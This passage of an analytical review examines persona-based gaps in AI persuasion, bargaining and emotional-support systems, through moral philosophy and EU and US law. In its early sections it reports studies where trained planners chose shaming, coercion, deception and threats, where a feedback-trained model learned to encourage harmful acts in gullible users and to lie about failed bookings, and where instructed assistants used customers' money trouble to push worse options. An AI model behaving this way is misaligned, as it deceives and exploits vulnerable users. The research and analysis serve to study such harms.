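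They nevertheless report no statistically significant difference, in a table note that doesn't name the test. Testing each comparison separately could easily miss a small shift across all 36. If personas had no effect, increases and decreases should have been about equally common. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share models and tasks, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as chance.

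Huang and colleagues suggest that personas make simulated users more predictable, and so easier to exploit. If "logical" users always respond to credibility appeals, a planner can learn to use little else with them. This is compatible with TRIP treating personas differently, since a planner can rely mainly on one strategy for each type. Such a planner would work less well on real people, who fit these types less neatly.

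Training favours different strategies for different goals. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* compares a planner's choices before and after self-play training. Strategies for seeking a commitment rose from 25.8 to 33.6 per cent of choices in charity dialogues, while gentler strategies rose from 43.2 to 54.4 per cent in emotional support.

Huang and colleagues then added pressure tactics to the planners' usual options to see whether the planners would choose them. In charity appeals, these included shaming, coercion and deception. In emotional support, they included minimising the problem and telling the person what to do, and in bargaining, threats. Over ten rounds of training, two planners chose such tactics increasingly often, and their success rates tended to rise too.

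In one example, a buyer wants a sofa and loveseat for \$380 and the seller asks for \$550. The buyer calls the furniture dated, warns that the seller may have to pay movers to take it away, and finally refuses to go above \$420, and the seller gives in. Huang and colleagues label the refusal a threat, though many people would call it ordinary bargaining, so their counts may include some mild behaviour.

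The success rates come from simulated users, which Huang and colleagues describe as too compliant to reject inappropriate demands. Real people might end the conversation, or feel worse after hearing that their problem was minor. The study doesn't report which personas faced the most pressure. If planners pressed reluctant users hardest, training would appear to close a gap even though the planners treated those users worse.

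### Learning which users give in

The ability to tell users apart can itself make harmful behaviour profitable. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of users reward a harmful reply, each giving the system an extra $g$, while everyone else penalises it by $l$. A system that must treat everyone alike gains from the harmful reply only if

$$\varepsilon g > (1-\varepsilon)\,l.$$

If $g$ and $l$ are equal, a system gains by giving everyone the harmful reply only if more than half of users are susceptible. But a system that can recognise the susceptible users gains by giving the harmful reply only to them, however few they are, so the majority's disapproval no longer protects them.

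Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this behaviour when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and users told it they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. Most users rated the model badly for encouraging them, but a minority, described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, liked the encouragement.

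Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention that the users were gullible. Training left the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language unchanged, because those tests lacked the cues that set off the harmful replies.

Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in a travel-booking task, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking.

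The experiment shows that training on users' approval can teach a model to single out susceptible people without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that TRIP, UDP or MASP do this. Its users were simulated, and its models are small and now old, though Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

More recent models can target vulnerable users without any special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as company chat assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then instructed it to steer customers towards the other. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, and others said the opposite.

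In one case, a customer asks whether to take a \$420 refund or a \$150 voucher and mentions that money is very tight. With no sales goal, the model recommends the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it recommends the voucher and gives the customer's tight finances as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. In the nine open models, the instruction increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for those who said money was no issue (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 12.4). For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less exploitation than those who said they knew a lot. Despite the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, so a model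 can be able to do this and still not do it. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, and no real customers decided whether to accept.

The customers in that test revealed a temporary situation rather than a personality trait. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) similarly found that people's susceptibility varied with how a model framed its message, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. It concludes that vulnerability isn't necessarily a fixed trait. A safeguard that protected only certain personas could therefore miss someone who is usually hard to persuade but has just lost their job.

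## When is a gap in persuasion or support unfair to the user?

A success rate measures how often the system achieves the developer's goal, which may not be the user's goal. In emotional support, a low rate for a group usually means that the group got less help. In persuasion and bargaining, a low rate may mean that the system left the group alone, and a high rate may mean that it exploited the group.

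The group with the lower success rate can even be the one that loses more. Let $\Delta_g$ be the added effect for group $g$, and let $v_g$ be the average value of the outcome to those who reach it only because of the system. The average benefit per user is then

$$B_g = \Delta_g \, v_g,$$

which is negative if the outcome leaves people worse off. Suppose a charity system brings in an extra 20 donations of \$10 from every 100 well-off users and an extra 10 from every 100 poor ones. Suppose also that giving \$10 costs a well-off person one unit of wellbeing and a poor person five, after allowing for the satisfaction of having given. The average loss is 0.2 units for well-off users and 0.5 for poor ones. The system succeeds half as often with poor users but costs them two and a half times as much. Success rates contain no information about $v_g$, so someone has to judge it separately.

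### Three users

Someone with \$40 left until payday might tell a charity system that they can't afford to give \$10. The charity would gain from the donation, but the user is better off keeping the money. The refusal follows from the user's own reasons, and if many poor users refuse for the same reason, the gap between income groups simply reflects their circumstances. A planner that talked more of them into giving would narrow the gap but treat them worse, especially if it kept asking after they had refused for that reason.

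The system could also treat this user badly by guessing that they are poor and never asking them to donate. Some people with little money want to give, and in Wang and colleagues' study of real people, income made no clear difference to who gave, though the sums were small. Philosophers call it paternalistic discrimination to withhold a choice from people for their own good because of a trait they have. *Paternalistic Discrimination* points out that when such a policy does benefit people, its effects can't be what makes it wrong. A better system would explain the charity equally well to everyone, ask for a donation, and accept a refusal.

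For example, a shop's sales agent might offer a camera at \$300, with permission to go down to \$240. One customer haggles and pays \$250, while an agreeable customer accepts the first small discount and pays \$285. Both conversations end in a sale, so there is no gap in success rate, but the agreeable customer pays \$35 more.

That customer may have had a reason to accept, because a quick and friendly purchase can be worth a few dollars to someone who hates haggling. We could check by asking whether they would still accept after learning what other people paid. In a similar test, Salvi and colleagues told readers which books were sponsored, and some of those the chatbot had tried to persuade then gave up their chosen book. If the camera buyer would object too, the higher price reflects what they didn't know and their reluctance to push back. The agent could easily have given them a better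 price by offering \$250.

This case is partly hypothetical. The nearest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who found that simulated agreeable sellers made larger concessions in the deals they closed. It is doubtful that these simulated sellers represent real agreeable people well.

The third user is an introvert who writes to a support system, "Bad week, can't sleep." The system suggests breathing exercises, and the user closes the app. An extravert with the same trouble describes the break-up that caused it and gets relevant help. Nobody gains from the failure, and the introvert had as much reason to want help, though perhaps less desire for a long conversation.

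A better system was also possible, at least in simulation, where PPDPP succeeded with introverts more than twice as often as ProCoT did. A low success rate does count against the system here, unless the critic failed to recognize relief that users expressed quietly.

### Is a gap a form of discrimination?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry first defines discrimination generically as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. This definition leaves open whether the treatment is wrong and what "because" means. On one view, the discriminator must have the trait in mind and treat it as a reason. On another, the trait only has to explain the disadvantage. The second view also covers indirect discrimination, in which a rule doesn't mention a trait but is worse for people who have it. For example, an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches will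 fire more women than men.

ProCoT and PPDPP have no component that estimates whether a user is introverted, so their gaps could at most be indirect discrimination. UDP estimates the user's persona and chooses strategies based on that estimate. Using the estimate to treat a group worse would be closer to direct discrimination, but in the support tests introverts were among those who gained most from UDP.

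A natural test is whether the introvert would have got a better reply as an extravert. According to the encyclopedia, which credits Hu with the point, such tests are difficult because someone has to choose what else to hold constant. The reply will be the same if the extraverted version of the user also writes four words, but it will probably be better if that version writes three paragraphs. We can't choose between these comparisons without first deciding whether a disadvantage for people who write little is a disadvantage for introverts.

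### The harm account

Even if a gap counts as discrimination, philosophers disagree about what would make it wrong, and the main accounts lead to different conclusions about the three users.

The political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong "because it makes people worse off". In *Moreau on Discrimination* (2020), he lists the three parts of his account as welfare, extra weight for people who are already badly off, and what people deserve. He adds that people who complain of discrimination are nearly always complaining, at least in part, that it left them worse off.

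On this account, the poor user who declines has no complaint because they have lost nothing. If the system had kept pressing them until they gave in and paid, the harm would matter more because they were already short of money. The agreeable buyer is \$35 worse off than a customer who haggled. That loss would matter much less if the buyer were rich, although a rich customer might feel just as wronged.

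Whether the app harmed the introvert depends on the alternative it is compared with. Berndt (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, measures harm by comparing how a person fares with how they would have fared in a relevant alternative. The introvert may have lost only a few minutes compared with having no app, but they have lost real help compared with using a system that handles short messages well. If a clinic had replaced its counsellors with the app, the relevant alternative might be a conversation with a counsellor.

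The main objection is that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone, as *Harmless discrimination* (2015) argues against Lippert-Rasmussen. If a company instructed its support system to give immigrants curt replies, one immigrant might give up on it, call a friend and get better help than the system gives anyone. The instruction would still seem wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that in such cases the act may be permissible while showing bad character. A program has no character to criticise, so here the criticism would have to fall on the people who wrote the instruction.

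Lippert-Rasmussen also warns that an act is not necessarily wrong just because it contributes to an objectionable pattern. One person's flight, for instance, makes almost no difference to global warming. The warning matters less for a dialogue system, because a single decision to release it can produce the whole pattern. One salesperson who overcharges agreeable customers may have little effect on agreeable people in general, but the developer of a widely used sales agent could affect millions of them.

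### Demeaning treatment

For the law professor Deborah Hellman, the wrong lies in demeaning people. According to *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (Hellman, 2014), an action demeans people if it expresses that they are less worthy of concern or respect and comes from someone with the power to put them down. Someone without that power can insult people but not demean them, just as an employee can usually only make a request of the boss, however rudely, while the boss can give the employee an order.

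The message depends on the social context. Hellman compares the rule that sent Black passengers to the back of the bus in the segregated American South with a school-bus rule that seats teenagers at the back. The school rule isn't demeaning, because teenagers don't face a wider pattern of exclusion and many like sitting there.

On this view the support system doesn't demean the introvert. A poor reply to a short message expresses nothing about the worth of introverts, and no history of exclusion gives it that meaning. The agreeable buyer's higher price doesn't express much either, since the buyer never learns of it. (People don't have to feel demeaned for the treatment to be demeaning, but there does have to be a demeaning message.)

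Repeatedly asking a poor user for money might express that their reasons for refusing don't count. It is less clear that a charity's chatbot has power over someone who can close the window. Hellman discusses a similar difference between a hotel that turns away Black travellers and a homeowner who refuses to rent them a room. Both express much the same contempt, but the hotel has more power. By that reasoning, a chatbot that controls a customer's refund, or someone's only access to counselling, could demean people in a way that an easily ignored fundraising chatbot could not.

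Hellman's account fits identity bias better than it fits personality gaps. One support model left out an immigrant's worry about rent and instead listed their immigration status as a cause of distress, which could reinforce an existing message that immigrants are a problem. One objection to the account is that a social meaning may have no moral weight of its own. The encyclopedia gives the example of a tourist who uses a slur without knowing what it means. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist isn't at fault for not knowing, it is hard to see why saying it was wrong.

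### Disrespect

Eidelson (2015) holds that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it disrespects people as persons. According to the encyclopedia, respecting someone on this view means trying to find out what their interests are, treating those interests as reasons, and giving them the same weight as other people's unless a different weight is justified.

The agreeable buyer's case fits this account well if the agent charges more because it has detected that the buyer is agreeable. Being agreeable is no reason for someone's interests to count less. The system treats the poor user disrespectfully if it handles their refusal only as an obstacle instead of accepting it.

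The account is harder to apply to a planner trained on success alone. Its reward in charity and bargaining omits all users' interests equally, which may be disrespectful but isn't obviously discriminatory. A program may also lack attitudes, in which case any disrespect has to come from the people who build or deploy it. A company that knew its support system was failing introverts, but didn't make a cheap fix because introverts rarely complain, would be discounting their interests. A company that never checked would also be at fault, since respect includes making an effort to find out.

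Guessing a user's persona isn't necessarily disrespectful. Eidelson (2013) argues in *Treating People as Individuals* that treating people as individuals requires respecting their individuality, but still allows generalisations about them. A system could reasonably infer from a few short messages that a user is introverted and ask simpler questions. Continuing to treat the user as an introvert after they had said they wanted to talk would be harder to defend.

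### Unequal standing

Sophia Moreau, a philosopher of law, argues that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways. It can keep a group in a lower social position, deny people goods they need to take part in society as equals, or restrict what she calls deliberative freedom. People have this freedom when they can decide how to live without always having to treat some trait of theirs as a drawback.

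In Jiang and colleagues' refund test, the company's assistant used a customer's lack of money as a reason to recommend the smaller voucher. This shows how a dialogue system could restrict what Moreau calls deliberative freedom. If such assistants became common, poor customers would have to think before every conversation about whether to hide that they were poor. Moreau's view could also support the introvert's complaint, if the system is the only mental health support the introvert can realistically get and such support counts as a basic good.

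So each account fits some cases and misses others. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) similarly concludes in *Wrongful Discrimination* that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal relations each explain some clear cases of direct discrimination but do less well with indirect and algorithmic discrimination. He doubts that any single factor will explain every case.

### Are personality and decision style like race or disability?

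People choose neither their race nor whether they are introverted or neurotic, but that doesn't settle whether personality deserves the same protection. Hardly anyone would protect eye colour, which is also unchosen, while religion and marital status can be protected even though they are partly chosen.

Lippert-Rasmussen's answer is that a trait must be socially salient, meaning that it affects how people treat one another in many areas of life. Race and sex affect treatment at work, in shops, in politics and in dealings with the police. Openness and decision style almost certainly don't, because most people couldn't say what a stranger's decision style is. Extraversion is less clear. It can affect who gets heard in a meeting and who makes friends easily, but people don't generally sort strangers into introverts and extraverts and give each group different rights or opportunities.

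Eidelson disputes this requirement, and on the broadest view any trait can be a ground for discrimination, even having been born in a pink hospital. A narrower view counts only traits that define disadvantaged groups. Low income would qualify, but introversion probably wouldn't. The narrower view has problems too, because low intelligence is also associated with poverty, yet few people would say a university discriminates when it prefers more able applicants.

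Neuroticism is the trait most likely to overlap with a legally protected characteristic. Someone who scores very high on it may also have an anxiety disorder, which the law may treat as a disability. A support system that fails this person may therefore be putting a disabled user at a disadvantage, as well as mismatching their conversational style.

Personality gaps are less likely to count as wrongful discrimination than gaps by race, disability or perhaps income. But a user can have a serious complaint without belonging to a protected group. A swindler who preys on trusting people wrongs them, even though trusting people aren't usually considered a social group.

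### When influence becomes manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes three ways to influence a decision, using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she openly argues that they will earn more commission, or offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she leaves them no acceptable alternative, for instance by threatening to fire them. She manipulates them if she hides how she is influencing their decision, for instance by threatening to fire them when she has no authority to do so.

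They identify three features of manipulative practices. The influence is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how the target makes decisions, and it targets particular people. Only hiddenness is essential to their definition, but closer targeting makes a practice more worrying. They count personality as an individual vulnerability and economic disadvantage as a structural one, and note that the two can make each other worse.

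On this definition, an openly emotional appeal for a charity isn't manipulation, and neither is a guilt trip that the user recognises, though some philosophers disagree about guilt trips. A system that openly presses a poor user for money may treat them badly without manipulating them. TRIP's story about being a parent who gave \$100 is different, because it gives the user a false belief about who is speaking. The voucher case has all three features, because the customer didn't know about the sales goal and the assistant used that particular customer's money trouble to pursue it.

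Whether the gap is unfair to the camera buyer depends on what the buyer can reasonably assume. At a flea market, buyers know prices are negotiable and sellers start high. Someone asking a shop's AI assistant for advice may assume it offers everyone the same price. If the assistant secretly infers that this buyer won't push back and withholds a discount for that reason, it is manipulating the buyer.

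Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm of manipulation is to autonomy, because people want to make their own choices even when someone else might choose better for them. By this standard, a system that secretly exploited a user's loneliness to get them to see a doctor would still have wronged them, even if the visit did them good and the benefit outweighed the wrong. A measure of how well users fare would miss this wrong.

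Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation fits machine learning poorly because it requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to single out susceptible users, though nobody intended it to. Its behavior may not count as manipulation under this definition, but the users would be just as badly off as if someone had intended it. Developers who know that training can have this result and don't check for it are at least careless.

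### Who is most easily moved?

If some groups are easier to influence than others, this can help or harm them. The best evidence comes from research on nudges, changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, gave 825 people five financial decisions, such as which of two credit card debts to pay off first. Each decision had one answer that saved the most money. For each decision, the program preselected the best answer, a worse one or none, and people could always change the selection.

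| Preselected option | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Best answer | 78 |
| None | 71 |
| Worse answer | 62 |

The effect of defaults was more than twice as large among people in the lower half of socioeconomic status, which combined income, education and occupation, as among those in the upper half. The difference between richer and poorer participants was therefore smaller with good defaults than with bad ones. Financial knowledge and skill with numbers apparently explained the result, because status no longer made a clear difference once the analysis accounted for them. Agreeableness did not explain it.

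Mrkva and colleagues found the same pattern with other nudges and with health decisions early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In those health decisions, the effect of a good default was over four times as large among people of below-average status. In a later study that included business students, status made no detectable difference, but people with less financial knowledge were again much easier to influence. Financial knowledge seems to predict who is easily influenced more reliably than status does, at least for financial choices.

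Participants in the first study also underestimated how much the default would affect them. They expected to answer about 65 per cent of questions correctly with a good default and 64 per cent with a bad one, but the actual figures were 78 and 62. Users may therefore be poor judges of whether a system could influence them, and a warning alone may not protect them.

These effects come from preselected boxes and may not carry over to conversations with dialogue systems. If they do, a system that encourages people to pay off expensive debt could reduce inequality by influencing less knowledgeable people most, while one that sells expensive debt would increase it. Making the helpful system influence everyone equally could remove much of its value to the people who need it most.

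A goal that is good on average can still be bad for some people. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan helps many workers save, but a low-paid worker who needs the money for rent may be worse off and still not opt out. High enrolment among low-paid workers could mean that the plan serves them well, or only that they haven't got round to opting out.

### The case that persona gaps are only a quality problem

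On one view, developers should improve a support system as they would any other product, without treating its gaps as a matter of justice. Every product suits some people better than others. A system that helps far more extraverts than introverts still helps some introverts, and those it doesn't help may be no worse off than without it. Introverts aren't an oppressed group, and some of the difference comes from what users choose to tell the system. Insisting on equal success rates could also make things worse, because the easiest way to close the gap would be to help fewer extraverts.

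Much of this is right for an optional app with good alternatives. It is less convincing when the app replaces something better, such as when a health service closes a helpline and offers a chatbot instead. Introverts could then be worse off than before, and the health service would have caused it.

Rates could be equalised by helping fewer extraverts, which is a good argument against insisting on equal rates but not against giving priority to people who are badly off. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, it would be better to help more of the users who are doing worst, and making the others worse off would do no good.

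The argument is weakest for persuasion and sales. The agreeable buyer who pays \$35 extra loses that money to the shop, rather than just missing an improvement the shop has yet to make, so the shop has a reason not to fix the problem.

### The case that persona gaps are an injustice

In emotional support, the people a system fails may be the ones who need it most. ProCoT succeeded about half as often with neurotic simulated users as with calm ones, and a tendency to anxiety and low mood is a large part of why people seek support. People don't choose that tendency, and it may already have made their work and relationships harder. The result isn't purely accidental either, because developers choose a training reward that lets easy successes make up for failures with difficult users. Someone who gets on badly with one counsellor can try another, but switching apps may not help, since many may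 rely on the same few language models and fail the same people in the same way.

A gap isn't unfair just because it follows from a trait people didn't choose. People don't choose to be tone-deaf, but a music app doesn't wrong them by being less useful to them. For the argument from unchosen traits to work, the help must also be important, the people who miss out must already be badly off, and the developer must reasonably have been able to do better. Those claims are plausible for a mental health service, but much less so for a shopping assistant that is slightly worse at recommending shoes to introverts. The argument about shared models also depends on whether different apps fail the same people, which the studies of support planners haven't tested.

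In persuasion, the gap itself may not be what is wrong. Suppose the shop got every customer to pay \$285 for the camera by lying about it. There would be no gap between agreeable customers and the rest, and no one could complain that the shop took advantage of agreeable people in particular. But the sales would still be unfair, because each customer could object to being lied to, whatever anyone else had paid.

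## Which laws apply to such gaps?

The main EU and US laws forbid certain ways of exploiting people. They also forbid disadvantaging people because of certain traits, though often only in services such as credit and housing. They don't forbid persona gaps as such. A gap in success rates can help show that a company has done one of the forbidden things, but it is rarely enough on its own.

### Manipulation and exploitation under the EU AI Act

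The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, comes closest to the subject in two bans in its Article 5. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives their wording, which comes down to these elements:

| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a person's or group's vulnerability |
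| Whom the ban protects | Anyone | People vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion: the person is much less able to make an informed decision, and decides something they otherwise wouldn't have | Material distortion |
| Harm | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

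The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that, despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even when nobody intends the manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings in training. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback, which learned to single out susceptible users, did much the same.

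Unlike a success rate, an added effect can show that people made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. But honest persuasion has an added effect too, so a regulator would also have to look at how the system got its results.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many other cases. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends partly on how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One example in the guidelines is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant, but the Commission doesn't regard that as significant harm. A \$10 donation would seldom qualify either, but repeatedly taking money from people who can't pay their rent might.

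The guidelines aren't binding, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, says that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

### Does a system that succeeds more with poor users break the ban?

Suppose a lender's chatbot persuades 30 per cent of users who are behind on their bills to take an expensive loan, but only 10 per cent of other users. Users who are behind on their bills have more reason to borrow, which could explain the difference without any exploitation. To prove exploitation, a regulator would have to establish each of its legal elements.

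Being behind on bills could count as a specific economic situation. The law's preamble mentions extreme poverty, and the guidelines add that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt may qualify. An income slightly below average probably wouldn't qualify. The chatbot would also have to exploit the situation, for instance by playing on users' fear of eviction. The guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in desperate financial trouble. The loan would also have to leave borrowers significantly worse off.

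None of these elements requires a comparison between groups, so the chatbot could violate the ban even if it performed equally well for every group. A charity system that succeeds less often with poor users, as in the inconclusive test by He, Liao and colleagues, falls well outside the ban.

The refund test by Jiang and colleagues is a harder case. Using a customer's lack of money to promote the smaller voucher looks like exploiting their economic situation, but it is debatable whether losing \$270 once is significant harm. The argument that it is would be stronger if the customer needed the money for rent, or if the company did this to thousands of people.

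### Why personality isn't on the list

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the exploitation ban that included "known or predicted personality traits", but the final law leaves them out. Article 5(1)(b) therefore protects an agreeable, introverted or anxious person only if the vulnerability also comes from age, disability or a social or economic situation.

The guidelines likewise don't treat loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, but they say that a system exploiting it might break the manipulation ban.

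The manipulation ban can apply in the same way to personality, because it protects everyone. The guidelines describe highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data or individual weaknesses as a possible manipulative technique. A system that inferred that a user found it hard to say no, and used this to sell them a ruinous investment, could break the ban. But the ban only covers manipulation, and a support system that gives introverts poor advice isn't manipulating them, however wide the performance gap.

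### Vulnerable consumers and equal treatment in the EU

EU consumer law has a lower threshold, because it doesn't require significant harm. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the test is normally how a sales practice would affect an average consumer. If the trader could foresee that the practice would distort the decisions only of an identifiable vulnerable group, the test becomes how it would affect an average member of that group. The directive defines this vulnerability by infirmity, age or credulity. Credulity is the closest that any of these lists comes to a personality trait, but it differs from agreeableness, because someone can know that a price is negotiable and still dislike haggling.

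In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission interprets the list broadly and says that vulnerability can also depend on context. A separate rule on aggressive selling already covers traders who knowingly exploit a serious misfortune. A trader whose assistant pushed someone to accept a worse refund because they had just lost their job could therefore break consumer law, even if the harm was too small for the AI Act.

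The directive covers businesses that promote, sell or supply products to consumers. It fits a sales agent well, but it usually doesn't cover a charity that only asks for a donation.

A disclosure rule may be the most useful one for the agreeable camera buyer who pays more than customers who haggle. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. If the agent set the price by estimating how hard the buyer would bargain, the shop should have said so, but it may still charge the higher price.

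EU equality law forbids discrimination by race or ethnic origin, and by sex, in goods and services offered to the public. The ban includes indirect discrimination, unless the practice has a good justification. A support service that gave Black users worse advice could therefore break the law even if no one intended it to. EU equality law doesn't cover income or personality. Its protection for disability, religion and sexual orientation is mostly limited to employment, though many national laws go further.

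### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. It isn't law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments have still to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

The proposal would widen the definition of vulnerability to include any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which would bring sudden money trouble or bereavement into the main test. It would also forbid all traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Because this ban is not limited to a list of protected traits, it could cover an agent that manipulates people through their personality.

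The proposed rule on personalised prices is much narrower. It would forbid profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to establish this. A trader whose planner had never estimated anyone's vulnerability could therefore charge vulnerable people more without breaking the rule, which would give traders some reason not to estimate it. In its impact assessment, the Commission had also favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed advertising rule doesn't contain one.

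Critics are still assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would protect consumers well against AI agents and personalised prices. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes much of the Act but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users.

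### Unequal effects under US federal law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy has unequal effects without a legitimate business justification. Planners such as PPDPP don't take a user's race or sex as an input, so a gap in their results would normally fall under disparate impact. Federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate impact claims over the past year.

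PolicyRisk's *CFPB Tweaks Credit Rules to Fight Hidden Lender Biases* lists the traits protected in credit, which include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Low income isn't among them, and lenders routinely consider income. A lender's chatbot that served poor applicants badly would raise a discrimination problem only if the gap also followed a protected trait, as it might with race.

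Even then, the claim is now uncertain, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule in April 2026 stating that the credit discrimination statute doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of intent to discriminate rather than those that merely create a negative impression. This matters for chatbots because one that was curt with some would-be borrowers might put them off without stating such an intent.

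The rule took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. In October two organisations sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Housing claims have a firmer basis. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it added safeguards against abusive ones, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains. One safeguard is that the plaintiff must identify the policy that caused a statistical disparity, not just show that the disparity exists. Someone suing over a letting agent's chatbot would therefore have to show that the system caused the difference, as researchers who study persona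 gaps also must.

The housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rules, and in August it still described this as a proposal. Deleting the rules wouldn't end disparate-impact claims. *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) points out that HUD doesn't call such claims invalid, but leaves the question to the courts.

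The Justice Department rescinded disparate-impact provisions of its own in December 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The FTC can still act against deception. Under its long-standing policy, when a practice targets a particular group, such as seriously ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. This test resembles the EU's test for vulnerable consumers and doesn't depend on a protected trait.

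### State rules on automated decisions and chatbots

Some states still act against practices that have unequal effects. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, covering housing, lending and businesses open to the public. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including lending, housing and healthcare, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

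State law also offers limited protection, especially to the poor. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), two women on public assistance challenged landlords who required tenants to earn three times the rent. The California Supreme Court held that the state's main civil rights law for businesses didn't prohibit discrimination based on economic status, and that a policy's unequal effects alone didn't violate it.

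Colorado came closest to a general rule on algorithmic discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent it in important decisions, such as those on loans, housing and healthcare. The state never implemented that law and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. They require businesses that use such technology for significant decisions to notify people and give them some rights to opt out. Neither set of rules is in force yet, and comforting someone or selling them a camera isn't normally a decision of this kind.

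State chatbot laws mostly set minimum protections for all users. California and New York require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that they are AI. Illinois goes further and forbids companies to offer therapy through AI alone. These laws may help the worst-served users most, because a required crisis referral should reach introverts as well as extraverts. But California's and New York's laws don't require companies to check whether their chatbots help some groups less than others. Colorado also has a new chatbot law, and Crenshaw (2026) gives the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to its draft rules in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

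### Which gaps the law reaches

Applied to the main cases, these laws give very uneven protection:

| Case | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant uses customers' money trouble to push a worse refund | Probably covered by consumer law, and by the AI Act if the harm is significant | Covered if the assistant deceives customers |
| A lender's chatbot is less helpful to Black applicants | Covered, even if unintended, unless justified | Covered if the lender treats applicants differently by race; claims based on effects alone are in dispute |
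| Agreeable customers pay more | The shop must disclose automated personalised prices, but may charge them | Generally lawful without deception |
| Poor users donate less often | Not covered | Not covered |
| Introverts get worse emotional support | Not covered | Not covered |

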